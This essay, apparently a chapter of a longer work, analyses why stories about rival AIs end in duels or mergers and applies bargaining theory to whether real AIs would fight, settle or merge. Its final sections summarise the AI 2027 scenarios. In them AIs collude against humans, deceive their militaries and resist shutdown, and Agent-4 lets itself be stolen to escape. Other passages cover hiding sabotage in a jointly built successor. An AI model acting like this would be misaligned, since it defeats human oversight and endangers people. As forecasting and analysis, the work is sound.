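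The survey is still useful as a record of what a well-informed viewer took away from about 120 popular titles. The takeaway that AIs will be "special" citizens, with their own jobs or legal status, ranks fifth, and the takeaway that they will be regular citizens ranks 12th. Many screen stories, then, contain whole societies of robots, but few draw their lesson from how the AIs deal with one another. Noessel set both citizenship takeaways aside as "pure fiction" on the grounds that AI with general intelligence was a long way off, a reason that looks much weaker now than in 2018.

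The survey doesn't record endings, so it can't show how often stories end in duels or mergers. To find out, at least two people would have to work separately, listing every story with two or more AIs, including novels and games, and counting the AIs at the beginning and end of each. Preferably, they wouldn't know what the count was for. Until someone does this, the claim that most such stories end with one AI is based on well-known examples. The possible dramatic causes can still be checked against those examples one at a time.

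### Closure

A story can stop without ending. In *More on narrative closure*, Klauk, Köppe and Onea (2016) give the example of a couple who run away through a winter forest because her father won't let them marry. The story has ended if it stops when they fall into a frozen pond and die, but not if it stops when they hear wolves and her father behind them.

In *Narrative Closure*, the philosopher Noël Carroll (2007) defines closure as the feeling of finality readers get when a story has answered all the questions it prominently raises. He gives most weight to "presiding macro-questions", which hold the reader's attention through most of the story. Smaller questions matter only if the reader needs their answers to understand the large ones. Novelists seem to work this way too. Carroll cites a 2006 radio interview in which Philip Roth said that a novel raises questions and the writer is finished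 when he has answered them.

One such question is which of two rival AIs will win. A duel or a merger resolves it more neatly than a settlement does, because a reader who sees two machines sign a treaty will start wondering which will break it.

If this is why writers use duels and mergers, both should come at the end. Duels generally do, as in *Vulcan's Hammer*, *Age of Ultron* and *Person of Interest*, where the rival machine dies in or near the last scenes. But most of the mergers come earlier. Colossus announces that it and Guardian are one before Forbin's side has tried to disarm the missiles. The three computers in Ellison's story merge in the backstory, Daedalus and Icarus merge before the player of *Deus Ex* makes the final choice, and Vision wakes up before the last battle. *Neuromancer* is the exception, because its merger finishes the main plot.

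Closure therefore explains duels much better than it explains mergers. A merger in the middle of a story makes the machines stronger and leaves the human characters worse off, so it raises more questions than it answers.

Closure doesn't have to come from the AIs, either. Klauk and colleagues point out that a story may have several plots and close only some of them. In William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying*, a family takes a dead woman to her burial place. Her husband comes home with the new wife and new teeth he wanted, but the reader never learns whether one of the sons gets free of him. Similarly, Banks finishes Dajeil's story in *Excession* but leaves the Minds disagreeing.

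They also distinguish plot closure from thematic closure, where the reader sees what a story is about even though its events remain unresolved. In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man who is late for his train asks a policeman the way and is told only "Give it up!" The reader never learns whether he reaches the station but understands his situation. Some of the finality of *The Invincible* comes from thematic closure, because Rohan's wish to leave the planet alone completes Lem's argument even though it changes nothing for the swarms.

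Some writers deliberately leave out closure, though they have less freedom to do so in a commercial thriller. Carroll mentions art films of the 1960s that withheld it to suggest that life has no meaning, and he doesn't think a story is worse just because it lacks closure.

### What happens when the story has to continue

If writers use these endings for closure, we would expect them to undo the endings when they need to continue the story. Six of the works have follow-ups that make this easy to check.

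| First work | What it closed | What the follow-up opened |
|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (1966) | Colossus controls every missile on Earth | People plot against it, and then the Martians arrive |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Two AIs become one | The merged mind breaks up |
| *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) | The Core's invasion stops | The Core returns behind the Catholic Church |
| *Maelstrom* (2001) | One superorganism acts in Clarke's name | Several digital monsters use her name |
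| *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) | The virus crisis ends | A new AI tries to take over |
| *Westworld*, third season (2020) | Rehoboam erases itself | A copy of Dolores rules humanity |

All six sequels reopen the conflict, as the closure explanation predicts, but only Gibson's takes a merged mind apart. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because any sequel needs a conflict, whatever the reason for the first ending, and writers tend to write sequels to stories that have something left to tell. Sequels that left everything settled would have been strong evidence against the explanation, but they were never very likely.

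The sequels by Jones and Gibson also contain a hint of the other explanation, that writers noticed something true about rival powers. Both bring in the new threat from space, which is a way to start another book but also suggests that the writers thought a mind that powerful was safe from anything on Earth.

Television is a cleaner test, because the same writers often write both kinds of ending. Vaage (2021), in *Five theses on the difficulty of ending Quality TV series*, notes that long series often postpone closure. Viewers still care about the end, according to *TV Finales* (2017), which quotes a regretful 1957 notice of the last *Nat King Cole Show*. A variety show has no plot to resolve, so part of what people want from a finale must be a proper goodbye.

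The closure explanation fits the last two season finales of *Person of Interest* and the end of *Terminator Zero*, where both AIs survive the only season, but three endings are a small sample.

The same essay names soap operas as perhaps the biggest exception to the importance of finales, because they thrive on not ending. Nuyens (2025), writing about serial stories, likewise separates closure from coming to an end. A soap opera closely resembles a population, with a large cast whose alliances and quarrels go on for decades with no final winner. The form would suit a story about many AIs better than a two-hour film does, but none of the well-known stories with several AIs uses it.

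### A small cast

A conflict between AIs requires only two of them, and each additional one takes the audience some effort to follow. This is probably why *Person of Interest* stopped at two and Simmons used only three factions.

These stories may usually end with one AI largely because they usually begin with two. If one of two AIs destroys or absorbs the other, only one is left, but the same event among twenty leaves nineteen. After Rucker's small boppers kill GAX, a city full of boppers remains.

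A small cast also helps explain the mergers that come too early in a story to provide closure. After the merger in *Colossus*, Forbin has one voice to argue with. In *Deus Ex*, Denton has one AI to join or destroy, and in *Maelstrom* countless programs that breed turn into something that can take an interest in Clarke.

However, readers of war novels and viewers of soap operas keep track of dozens of characters without much trouble. AIs may be hard to follow more because they have no faces than because there are many of them. Kirkus complained that the ships in *Excession* weren't real characters, not that there were too many characters.

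### Something for people to lose

Readers mostly care about what happens to people, so a contest between machines has to matter to the human characters. This is easy in a duel, because the people can depend on one of the machines, as Finch's team depends on the Machine. A merger matters to people because they can no longer play the machines off against each other.

A large population of AIs could cause much more diffuse harm, such as lower wages, unfair court decisions or accidents for which nobody accepts responsibility. Noessel's list of imperatives missing from screen stories covers similar risks, including disrupted labour markets, unequal benefits, and gaps in the law on liability and criminal justice. Screen stories favour harms with a victim and a culprit, such as the malicious AI, autonomous weapons and torture of simulated minds that he did find.

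Human stakes help to explain why these stories centre on people, but they do little to explain why the AIs duel or merge instead of reaching a settlement. Everyone's life could depend on whether two computers keep a treaty, and those stakes would be high enough for a film. In "The Evitable Conflict", humanity's future depends on four machines that neither fight nor merge. In *Sea of Rust*, every human is already dead, yet the giant minds go on fighting and absorbing robots.

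### Combat and marriage

Both endings are far older than computers. Saint George kills the dragon, and *As You Like It* closes with four weddings. Lord Byron joked in the third canto of *Don Juan* that a death finishes every tragedy and a marriage ends every comedy. He suggested that writers stop there because they fear that describing what comes next would disappoint.

The duel in *Person of Interest* closely follows the old pattern of combat. Each side has a champion, the hero's champion dies, and a copy of it comes back from the fight. Nolan himself made the comparison with champions.

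*Neuromancer* has much in common with a traditional comedy, in which an older relative keeps two lovers apart until a clever servant tricks everyone. Here, the law and the Tessier-Ashpools keep the AIs apart. Marie-France planned the merger, her husband killed her, and Wintermute schemes to get around the family with hired help. *Colossus* is closer to a parody. The two governments, like disapproving parents, cut the line between the machines, which threaten to kill millions unless it is restored. The machines then set up a new society, as the couple in a comedy would, but nobody else has any choice in it.

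But the comparison fails at its most important point, because after a wedding there are still two people, who have made promises and may later quarrel about them. In the terms used for AIs, a marriage is a settlement, so writers who were copying it would leave Wintermute and Neuromancer separate and bound by an agreement. Instead they take "the two become one" literally, and Neuromancer never agrees to the match. The old form may explain why a merger feels like an ending, but not why one of the minds has to disappear.

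The dramatic explanation also risks explaining too much, because combat and marriage are such broad categories that a determined critic could fit almost any plot into one of them. "The Evitable Conflict" is hard to fit into either, and so is *The Invincible*, where the humans leave.

### Cost on screen

Noessel thinks some subjects are missing because they don't work well on film. Designing an AI is slow and repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. Stories in which one system monitors another are also difficult, he says, because the writer has to explain both the AI and its monitor without boring the audience. A film about several AIs that restrain one another would have the same problem with each of them.

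Noessel suggests that robots who look human are popular partly because an actor and a few lines of dialogue cost less than computer graphics. An AI villain needs a larger effects budget, but it lets the studio avoid offending a real group of people by casting them as the villains.

Production costs can help explain why populations of AIs are rare on screen, but not why novelists thought of duels and mergers in the first place. Nearly all the detailed accounts of populations are in novels, and the film *I, Robot* replaced Asimov's four Machines with one. But *Vulcan's Hammer*, *Colossus*, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and *Neuromancer*, which use the two endings, all began in print, where adding more AIs costs nothing.

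Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), which is in Noessel's survey, shows that portraying a population of AIs needn't be expensive. A lonely man falls in love with an AI called Samantha, who exists only as a voice. She eventually tells him that she is talking to thousands of others at the same time and that all the AIs like her are leaving. The viewer learns about a whole society of AIs through one voice actor. The film doesn't show how those AIs reached their decision, and writing those scenes would have been harder than paying for them.

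### How far an ending should change someone's mind

Closure and a small cast are the best explanations in these tests. Closure explains why duels come at the end of a story, and a small cast explains why mergers come in the middle and why there are only two AIs to begin with. Neither explanation depends on what real AIs would do, which affects how much a reader should learn about them from another story in which one AI is left.

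Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that real rival AIs would consolidate into one. (Bargaining theory is a better place than fiction to look for reasons to believe that.) Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that writers use a duel or a merger 80% of the time if real AIs would consolidate, and 70% of the time if they wouldn't. Reading one story with a duel or a merger then raises the reader's estimate only to about 53%.

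The effect would be much larger if writers used these endings only 20% of the time in worlds where rivals wouldn't consolidate. If there were 100 writers in those worlds and 100 in worlds where rivals would consolidate, the first group would write 20 stories ending in duels or mergers and the second would write 80. Of those 100 stories, 80 would come from worlds with consolidation, so reading one should raise the reader's estimate of the probability of consolidation from 50% to 80%.

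Writers in worlds with consolidation behave the same way in both calculations, so the results differ only because of how often writers in worlds without it use a duel or merger anyway.

Nobody can observe that number directly, but stories about rivals whose real behaviour is well known give some idea of it. Fictional detectives solve nearly every murder, while real police forces leave many unsolved. Real criminal gangs can share a city for decades, but in *Person of Interest* Samaritan's sniper shoots both gang leaders in one episode. Writers evidently choose decisive endings whether or not real rivalries end that way, so 70% seems much closer to the truth than 20%.

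With the same numbers, an unusual ending is more informative than a typical one. Writers avoid duels and mergers 20% of the time if consolidation is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. A story that avoids both should lower the reader's belief from 50% to 40%, about three times the change that a duel or merger produces. This assumes that the writer wasn't just avoiding a cliché. Banks may have been avoiding one, since *Excession* came out twelve years after *Neuromancer*. Asimov had hardly any cliché to avoid in 1950, but his four Machines all obey the same law, so readers can learn little from his ending about what he would have expected from machines with different goals.

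## Would rival AIs really fight to the end or merge? The bargaining argument

Bargaining theory partly supports the endings that writers choose. It gives a fairly good reason to expect rival AIs to make a deal, a weaker reason to expect them to merge, and much less reason to expect a long, destructive duel.

### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Wars destroy things the winner would have liked to keep. Two rivals who could foresee the result of a war would both do better by agreeing to that result in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops rivals from reaching such agreements.

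In his simplest example, two people divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (0.5 × $100 − $20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight.

More generally, suppose that side A would win with probability p, and that fighting would make A and B lose the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, whichever side wins. A expects p − c_A from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. If a deal gives A the share x, A prefers it to war when x is above p − c_A, and B prefers it when x is below p + c_B. The range between those two numbers, called the bargaining range, is c_A + c_B wide, so some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, as long as fighting involves some loss.

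The bargaining range exists however unequal the sides are. If A would win 99% of the time and each side would lose 1% of what is at stake by fighting, the range for A's share runs from 98% to 100%, and B's best deal is close to surrender. A story in which a much stronger AI takes over without a battle is consistent with the theory.

Fearon's argument assumes that there is a true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The third assumption may hold even for two AIs that want incompatible things, because a lottery can divide almost anything. Fearon notes that Mafia dons have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. He thought that a truly indivisible prize could, in principle, leave no room for a deal, but Powell (2006) showed that even then there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting.

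*freeing thucydides*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to AIs. Even if their goals are completely incompatible, both should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. The exception, which the essay treats as contrived, is an AI that values its rival's losses for their own sake. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, also thinks pure spite is unlikely, but describes how milder forms could arise. If training rewards an AI for beating its opponents and not for doing well in absolute terms, hurting them is as good as improving its own performance.

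### Dividing what a fight would waste

*AI-2027 Response* (Gatlen Culp, 2025) responds to a forecast in which a strong American AI and a weaker Chinese one build a successor together. For illustration, Culp supposes that if they fought instead, there would be a 50% chance that both were destroyed, a 40% chance that the stronger won and a 10% chance that the weaker won.

If winning everything is worth 1, and losing or mutual destruction is worth 0, then fighting is worth 0.4 to the stronger AI and 0.1 to the weaker. A deal that gives the stronger AI a share s, or a probability s of getting everything, is worth s to it and 1 − s to its rival. The stronger AI gains if s is above 0.4, and the weaker gains if s is below 0.9, since 1 − s is then above 0.1. Any deal with s between 0.4 and 0.9 is therefore better for both than fighting.

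Culp suggests a contract that he compares to Russian roulette. A random draw deletes the weaker AI with 80% probability and the stronger with 20%. In a fight, the stronger AI would have a 40% chance of winning and the weaker a 10% chance. The contract keeps that ratio but removes the risk of mutual destruction, so each AI's chance of surviving doubles.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, which here is (s − 0.4)(0.9 − s). That product is zero at s = 0.4 and s = 0.9 and peaks halfway between, at s = 0.65. Each side therefore gains 25 of the 50 percentage points that a fight would waste.

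| Outcome | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Both destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Culp's contract | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining solution | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Both deals are much better than war for both AIs, but the stronger would prefer the first and the weaker the second. Suppose the stronger AI has bound itself to refuse anything under 80%, and the weaker has bound itself to refuse anything under 35%. Their demands add up to 115%, so they fight. Clifton calls this the problem of incompatible commitments. Being better at keeping promises doesn't solve it, because each AI is already keeping a promise it made before it knew the other's.

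Under Culp's contract, one AI keeps running with its goals unchanged and the other is deleted. This is the same outcome as a fictional duel, without the fight.

### How the deal can disappear

In the example, both AIs know the odds. Suppose instead that the stronger puts its own chance of winning at 70% and the weaker puts its own at 40%. The stronger now wants s above 0.7. The weaker wants 1 − s above 0.4, which means s below 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

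In Culp's numbers, the true chances of winning add up to only 50%, so the two AIs have to overrate their chances by a combined total of at least 50 percentage points before the bargaining range closes. Here they overrate them by 60. A fight that destroys little leaves less room for error, because the true chances add up to nearly 100%. A very destructive fight therefore gives rivals more to gain from a deal and makes the deal less sensitive to their overconfidence.

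Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so if two very capable minds disagree, the cause has to be secrets. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

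AIs might have a way around this that Japan lacked. Clifton suggests that each could make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other, then report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. This assumes that each copy is genuine. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a related arrangement, in which one program reveals a secret on condition that the other commits to a particular agreement. An AI could then disclose how strong its weapons are in return for a binding promise that its rival won't use the details against it. If AIs can both disclose information conditionally and make binding commitments, an outcome without waste is always available, though they might not choose it.

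The other obstacle is that rivals may agree on the odds and still be unable to trust each other. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The usual remedy of repeating the game and punishing cheats doesn't work here, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

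This problem is especially severe for Culp's contract. If the weaker AI loses the draw, it can accept deletion or fight with a 10% chance of winning, so it has reason to fight. The stronger AI has even more reason to break the deal if it loses. Culp recognizes this. Something has to ensure that the loser is deleted without giving either AI the means to delete the other beforehand, and no stronger third party exists to enforce the deal.

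Changes in power make promises even harder to keep. Suppose the weaker AI has a 10% chance in a fight today but will have only 1% after its rival's next upgrade. The rival can promise it 20% of everything for ever, but after the upgrade the rival can renegotiate, and the weaker AI will have to accept very little. It may therefore do better to fight now. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining power may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. The rising power can offer compensation in advance, but in his model it can give at most everything available today, which isn't enough if most of the value lies in the future. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including first-strike advantages and disputes over territory that affects later bargaining. The problem would be close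 to its worst for AIs that improve within months and plan for centuries.

An early deal could avoid some of this. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share at least some later resources while neither knows which of them would dominate, so neither gives up a lead it is sure of having. AI tools would help enforce the settlement, and nobody would have to merge.

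### Building a joint successor

Merging is attractive because it could remove the trust problem. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to the SL4 mailing list, began with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade and pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge and pay to keep managers and employees working for the owners rather than for themselves, a cost that companies can never eliminate.

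Two AIs could largely avoid it by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, transferring all their information and property to it, and letting it act for both. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it together. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, because an existing AI can hide things, whereas both parties would watch each step of the new one's construction. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

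He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted outsider checking that they had done so. He expected this process to stop early, because there is no outsider when only two groups are left.

A joint successor counts as a fusion by union if the AIs that built it hand everything over to it and shut down, and as a settlement if they keep running and built it only to police a treaty.

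Dai's argument is the best one that the mergers in fiction are realistic, but it describes a merger with a negotiation followed by an inspection, which the well-known stories leave out. In *Neuromancer*, nobody discusses terms and one of the AIs never agrees. In *Colossus*, the viewer never learns whether Guardian got anything in return.

### What the merged AI would want

The simplest way to combine two parties' goals comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each party, the new AI maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each party counts. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would help one party without hurting the other. If the parties settle for a plan that isn't, at least one of them misses a gain that would not have hurt the other.

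In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that fixed weights are enough only when both parties have the same beliefs. His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

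With fixed weights, the robot can't use this disagreement. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it always cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is lower, Bob does. But suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of winning this bet, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers it to an even split.

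A Pareto optimal robot has to settle such bets all the time. It judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. Dai had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals, but in the cake example that leaves the weights fixed and loses the gain from the bet.

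This could have a large effect over many observations. Suppose one AI assigned twice as much probability as the other to each of ten successive observations. Starting from equal weights, the successor would end up favouring the better predictor's goals by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, so the merger would look much like an absorption. Both AIs would have agreed to these terms at the start because each expected to be the better predictor.

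The weights also don't settle how much each party should get. Critch points out that giving one side everything is Pareto optimal too, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights, considering what each could get by refusing. In Culp's example, weights alone can't specify the 65/35 deal. If each AI values resources in simple proportion to their amount, a successor with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 does best by spending everything on the first goal, because every unit spent on that goal counts for more. With equal weights, every division is equally good. The AIs would have to write the division into the contract or draw lots. Cake is easier to divide because the first half is worth more than the second, so a machine with roughly equal weights will choose to share.

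Each party also has a reason to lie about what it could get without a deal. Suppose the stronger AI persuades its rival that its chance of winning a fight is 60% when it is really 40%, while the weaker AI's chance stays at 10%. The Nash solution then gives the stronger AI 75%, the midpoint between 60% and 90%, which is 10 points more than it would have got without the lie.

### Why merging is harder than making a treaty

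Dai assumes that the two AIs can write down what they want and check that the new machine wants it. Both steps look difficult for AIs made of large neural networks. Culp argues that a network's values are spread throughout its structure, so nobody can simply move them to another machine. He estimates, roughly and by intuition, a 90% chance that the stronger AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. A merger would be harder still, because it requires mixing two sets of values rather than copying one. A long project would also give human overseers time to notice and other developers time to build something stronger.

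Then the weaker AI has to verify the result. A much more capable partner may be able to hide something in the successor that the weaker AI can't find. Culp compares this to buying a used car from a dealer who knows its faults. *freeing thucydides* also warns that one side could subtly sabotage a successor they had trained together, and notes that inspecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) doesn't show how it will behave. Watching the construction, as Dai proposed, works well for a program whose every line has a known purpose, but less well for a trained network, because both sides can watch every step of the training and still not understand the result.

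A treaty requires less than a merger because each side only has to check what the other does, such as how many data centres it runs, without understanding everything it wants. If a treaty fails, each side also keeps some means of defending itself, while an AI that has given everything to a sabotaged successor has none. The bargaining argument favours a settlement over war if fighting would use up or destroy a lot of resources, the two sides roughly agree on the odds, and something will hold them to the deal as their power changes. A merger requires the same conditions, except that the successor might be able to enforce the deal itself. It also requires solutions to value extraction and verification.

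Dai's point about resources does count in favour of fusion in the long run, because a treaty needs monitoring for as long as it lasts. If merging eventually became safe and took few resources, two AIs that had lived under a treaty for a century might choose it.

AIs would have to survive until they can design a trustworthy successor or inspect a rival's mind, and Clifton points out that they may be able to start a disastrous conflict well before then. An AI that stops to build a more transparent version of itself may also fall behind one that doesn't. Becoming a little better at commitment could even make matters worse, because it also makes threats more believable.

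### Does bargaining lead to a singleton?

Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton include technological leads and the cost of arms races. He also thinks only a singleton may be able to solve some other problems that any group of long-lived AIs would face. One is a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up resources they could have shared. Another is an uncontrolled evolutionary process that leads to an outcome everybody hates. He adds that a singleton the parties create in advance could share its benefits more equally than one that a single winner imposes.

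*freeing thucydides*, which its author labels speculative, gives two routes by which a single authority ends up with all the hard power. If AI makes power shift quickly, one actor may outgrow all the others. If it doesn't, and nobody can tell who would win a fight, all the actors gain by having AIs negotiate and enforce a deal in which the actors give up their military power for other benefits. Since the resulting authority doesn't age and has no outside rivals, it could keep its power indefinitely.

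The first route gives some support to stories that end with one surviving AI, although that AI may not have to fight. The second route needs only one enforcer, and many AIs with different goals could continue to exist under it. It is therefore a reason to expect a single authority in the end, but not much reason to expect a single AI.

A serious argument against signing up is that a bad singleton, as Bostrom notes, would face none of the checks that a badly run country does. When one country ruins its economy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to neighbours that do better. An AI unsure how the enforcer would turn out might prefer a looser treaty, even a wasteful one.

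### A third AI

Two AIs need each other's consent to avoid a fight, but when there are three, any two can make a deal against the third. Suppose three equally strong AIs are dividing the world, and any two can defeat the other with almost no losses. If each has a third, two can combine and take half each. The loser can then offer one of them 60% to change sides and keep 40% for itself. This can go on indefinitely, because in any three-way split, some two AIs hold two thirds or less between them and could take everything together. The three could still avoid waste by agreeing, but a new offer can upset any division unless something binds them all.

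Critch notes that his results extend from two players to any number. But they describe what a joint successor should do for its members, not which AIs will become members. Alliances might grow until one contained everybody, as Dai expected, or they might keep breaking up.

New AIs are an even bigger difficulty. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether advanced AI will leave the world with one dominant power or several, gives as a natural first guess that one power will result if the first ambitious system gains strength quickly compared with the delay before the second arrives. This guess needs to be more precise, as the draft notes, but the timing clearly matters for bargaining too. If two AIs have divided the world 65/35, nothing is left for a third that appears a year later. If the third can do enough damage, they will have to give it a share, and both will have known this when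 they decided what their own deal was worth.

The two AIs could avoid reopening the deal by preventing anyone from building a third, but that would take something close to control of the whole world. Culp doubts that even the leading American company could keep its domestic competitors out, because employees change jobs, papers and released models spread knowledge, and several of the other companies have great political influence. If new AIs arrive faster than the existing ones can agree on terms, two AIs may never get as far as a merger offer.

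## Forecasts written as stories, and new films, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read forecast published in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might build AI far more capable than any human. In one of its endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI design a third AI to replace them both, as in Dai's idea of a joint successor. Culp was answering this forecast when he proposed his Russian roulette contract.

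*AI 2027* is a scenario, a forecast written as a dated story that readers should judge for plausibility. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, and repeated this many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of the main players, and took comments from more than 100 people. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans in every area, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

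The authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. If so, their forecast is a better test than a film of whether rival AIs tend to fight or merge, because nobody chose the ending to please an audience.

### How *AI 2027* gets down to two AIs

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, a name invented to avoid singling out a real company. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In China, the government gathers the best researchers into a collective under one company, DeepCent, which steals a copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind.

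OpenBrain mainly uses its AIs to do AI research, so its progress keeps accelerating. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. A competitor one month behind then has about four years of ordinary research to catch up on, so the other American companies hardly matter after that.

Agent-4 cares about research and its own growth, and finds the company's rules annoying. When researchers see signs of this, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, each of which follows from a 6–4 vote.

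### The race ending is a fusion

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. By 2028, Agent-5 is advising most of the American government. Only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things but agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let their AIs build and run enormous numbers of factories.

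In 2029, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Humans think it will want America and China to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it. In 2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then spreads through the solar system.

A box in *AI 2027* explains why neither AI cheats during the handover. If Agent-5 breaks the deal when Consensus-1 is running on 30% of America's AI infrastructure, Agent-5 has to fight that 30% as well as everything China has. Cheating becomes more dangerous as each side replaces more of its infrastructure. This is a weak deterrent at the beginning, because with 1% replaced, an AI that wants to shoot first is in almost the same position as Fearon's gunslinger. The plan also requires both AIs to know what Consensus-1 will want, which *AI 2027* expects to be easy once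 someone has solved the general problem of giving a superintelligence a chosen goal.

This ending is a fusion by union, because the two AIs hand everything over to a joint successor and stop running. In practice, it could easily be an absorption. The story closes with the Earth rebuilt as Agent-4's utopia, covered in laboratories and data centres, where bioengineered creatures sit in offices approving of everything. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the Chinese AI's goals are represented too, but they left out the details because it "didn't seem important". *Colossus* also leaves out how Guardian's goals are represented. Anyone using the scenario to judge whether a weaker AI would agree to merge would most need to know what that AI gets in return.

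### The slowdown ending is a settlement

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of AIs whose reasoning people can read, at least at first. The last, Safer-4, actually shares its owners' goals. Meanwhile, the president shuts down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

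DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks for an offer. Because Safer-4's side is stronger, they agree that it will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent.

The two AIs don't trust each other, so they design an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, and special chips to run it on. They get both countries to install the chips by presenting them as part of an ordinary peace treaty. Once most of the world's AI chips are enforcing the deal, a country that wants to attack the other must first win a civil war. Safer-4 tells the White House about all of this, while the Chinese leaders hear only about the public treaty.

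The two versions of Consensus-1 do different jobs. In the race ending it replaces the AIs that made it, and in the slowdown ending it enforces a deal between them. The slowdown ending isn't entirely consistent about this, because it also describes both countries replacing their old AIs with Consensus-1. But later versions of Safer-4 go on advising people, and in 2030 China's AIs sabotage the government's response to protests, as DeepCent-2 had agreed. The makers evidently survive, so the ending is a settlement. It is probably also a singleton, since most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

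"AI 2027" therefore reaches a merger in one ending and a settlement in the other, from the same starting point. One plausible reason is that in the race ending neither AI answers to anyone, so each is free to give up its separate existence. In the other ending, Safer-4 works for people who want to stay in charge, and a merger would build some of DeepCent-2's goals into the AI they depend on.

### A closer race with four companies

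By the beginning of 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for the lead in AI, and a single leader like OpenBrain looked less realistic. Steven Veld wrote AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* with help from the *AI 2027* team and changed two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

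| Time | Companies still competing | Main AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | OpenBrain, NeuroMorph, Elaris, DeepCent | One line of models from each |
| Mid-October 2027 | OpenBrain, Elaris, DeepCent | Agent-4, Elara-3, Deep-1 |
| November 2027 | Elaris, DeepCent | Agent-4, Elara-3, Deep-2 |
| End of 2028 | Elaris, DeepCent | The same three, with Consensus-1 as enforcer |

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. At DeepCent, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, Deep-1, form something like a "corporate merger", with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together. Agent-4 and Deep-1, which soon becomes Deep-2, remain separate AIs with their own goals, and they later claim separate shares of space. No one enforces their settlement. As Veld explains, they cooperate only because neither can take over alone, and each would betray the other if it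 could.

The actual mergers are between companies. After the press reports that Agent-4 may be dangerous, NeuroMorph merges with Elaris. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, which keeps Elara-3 as its only flagship AI. The president then orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

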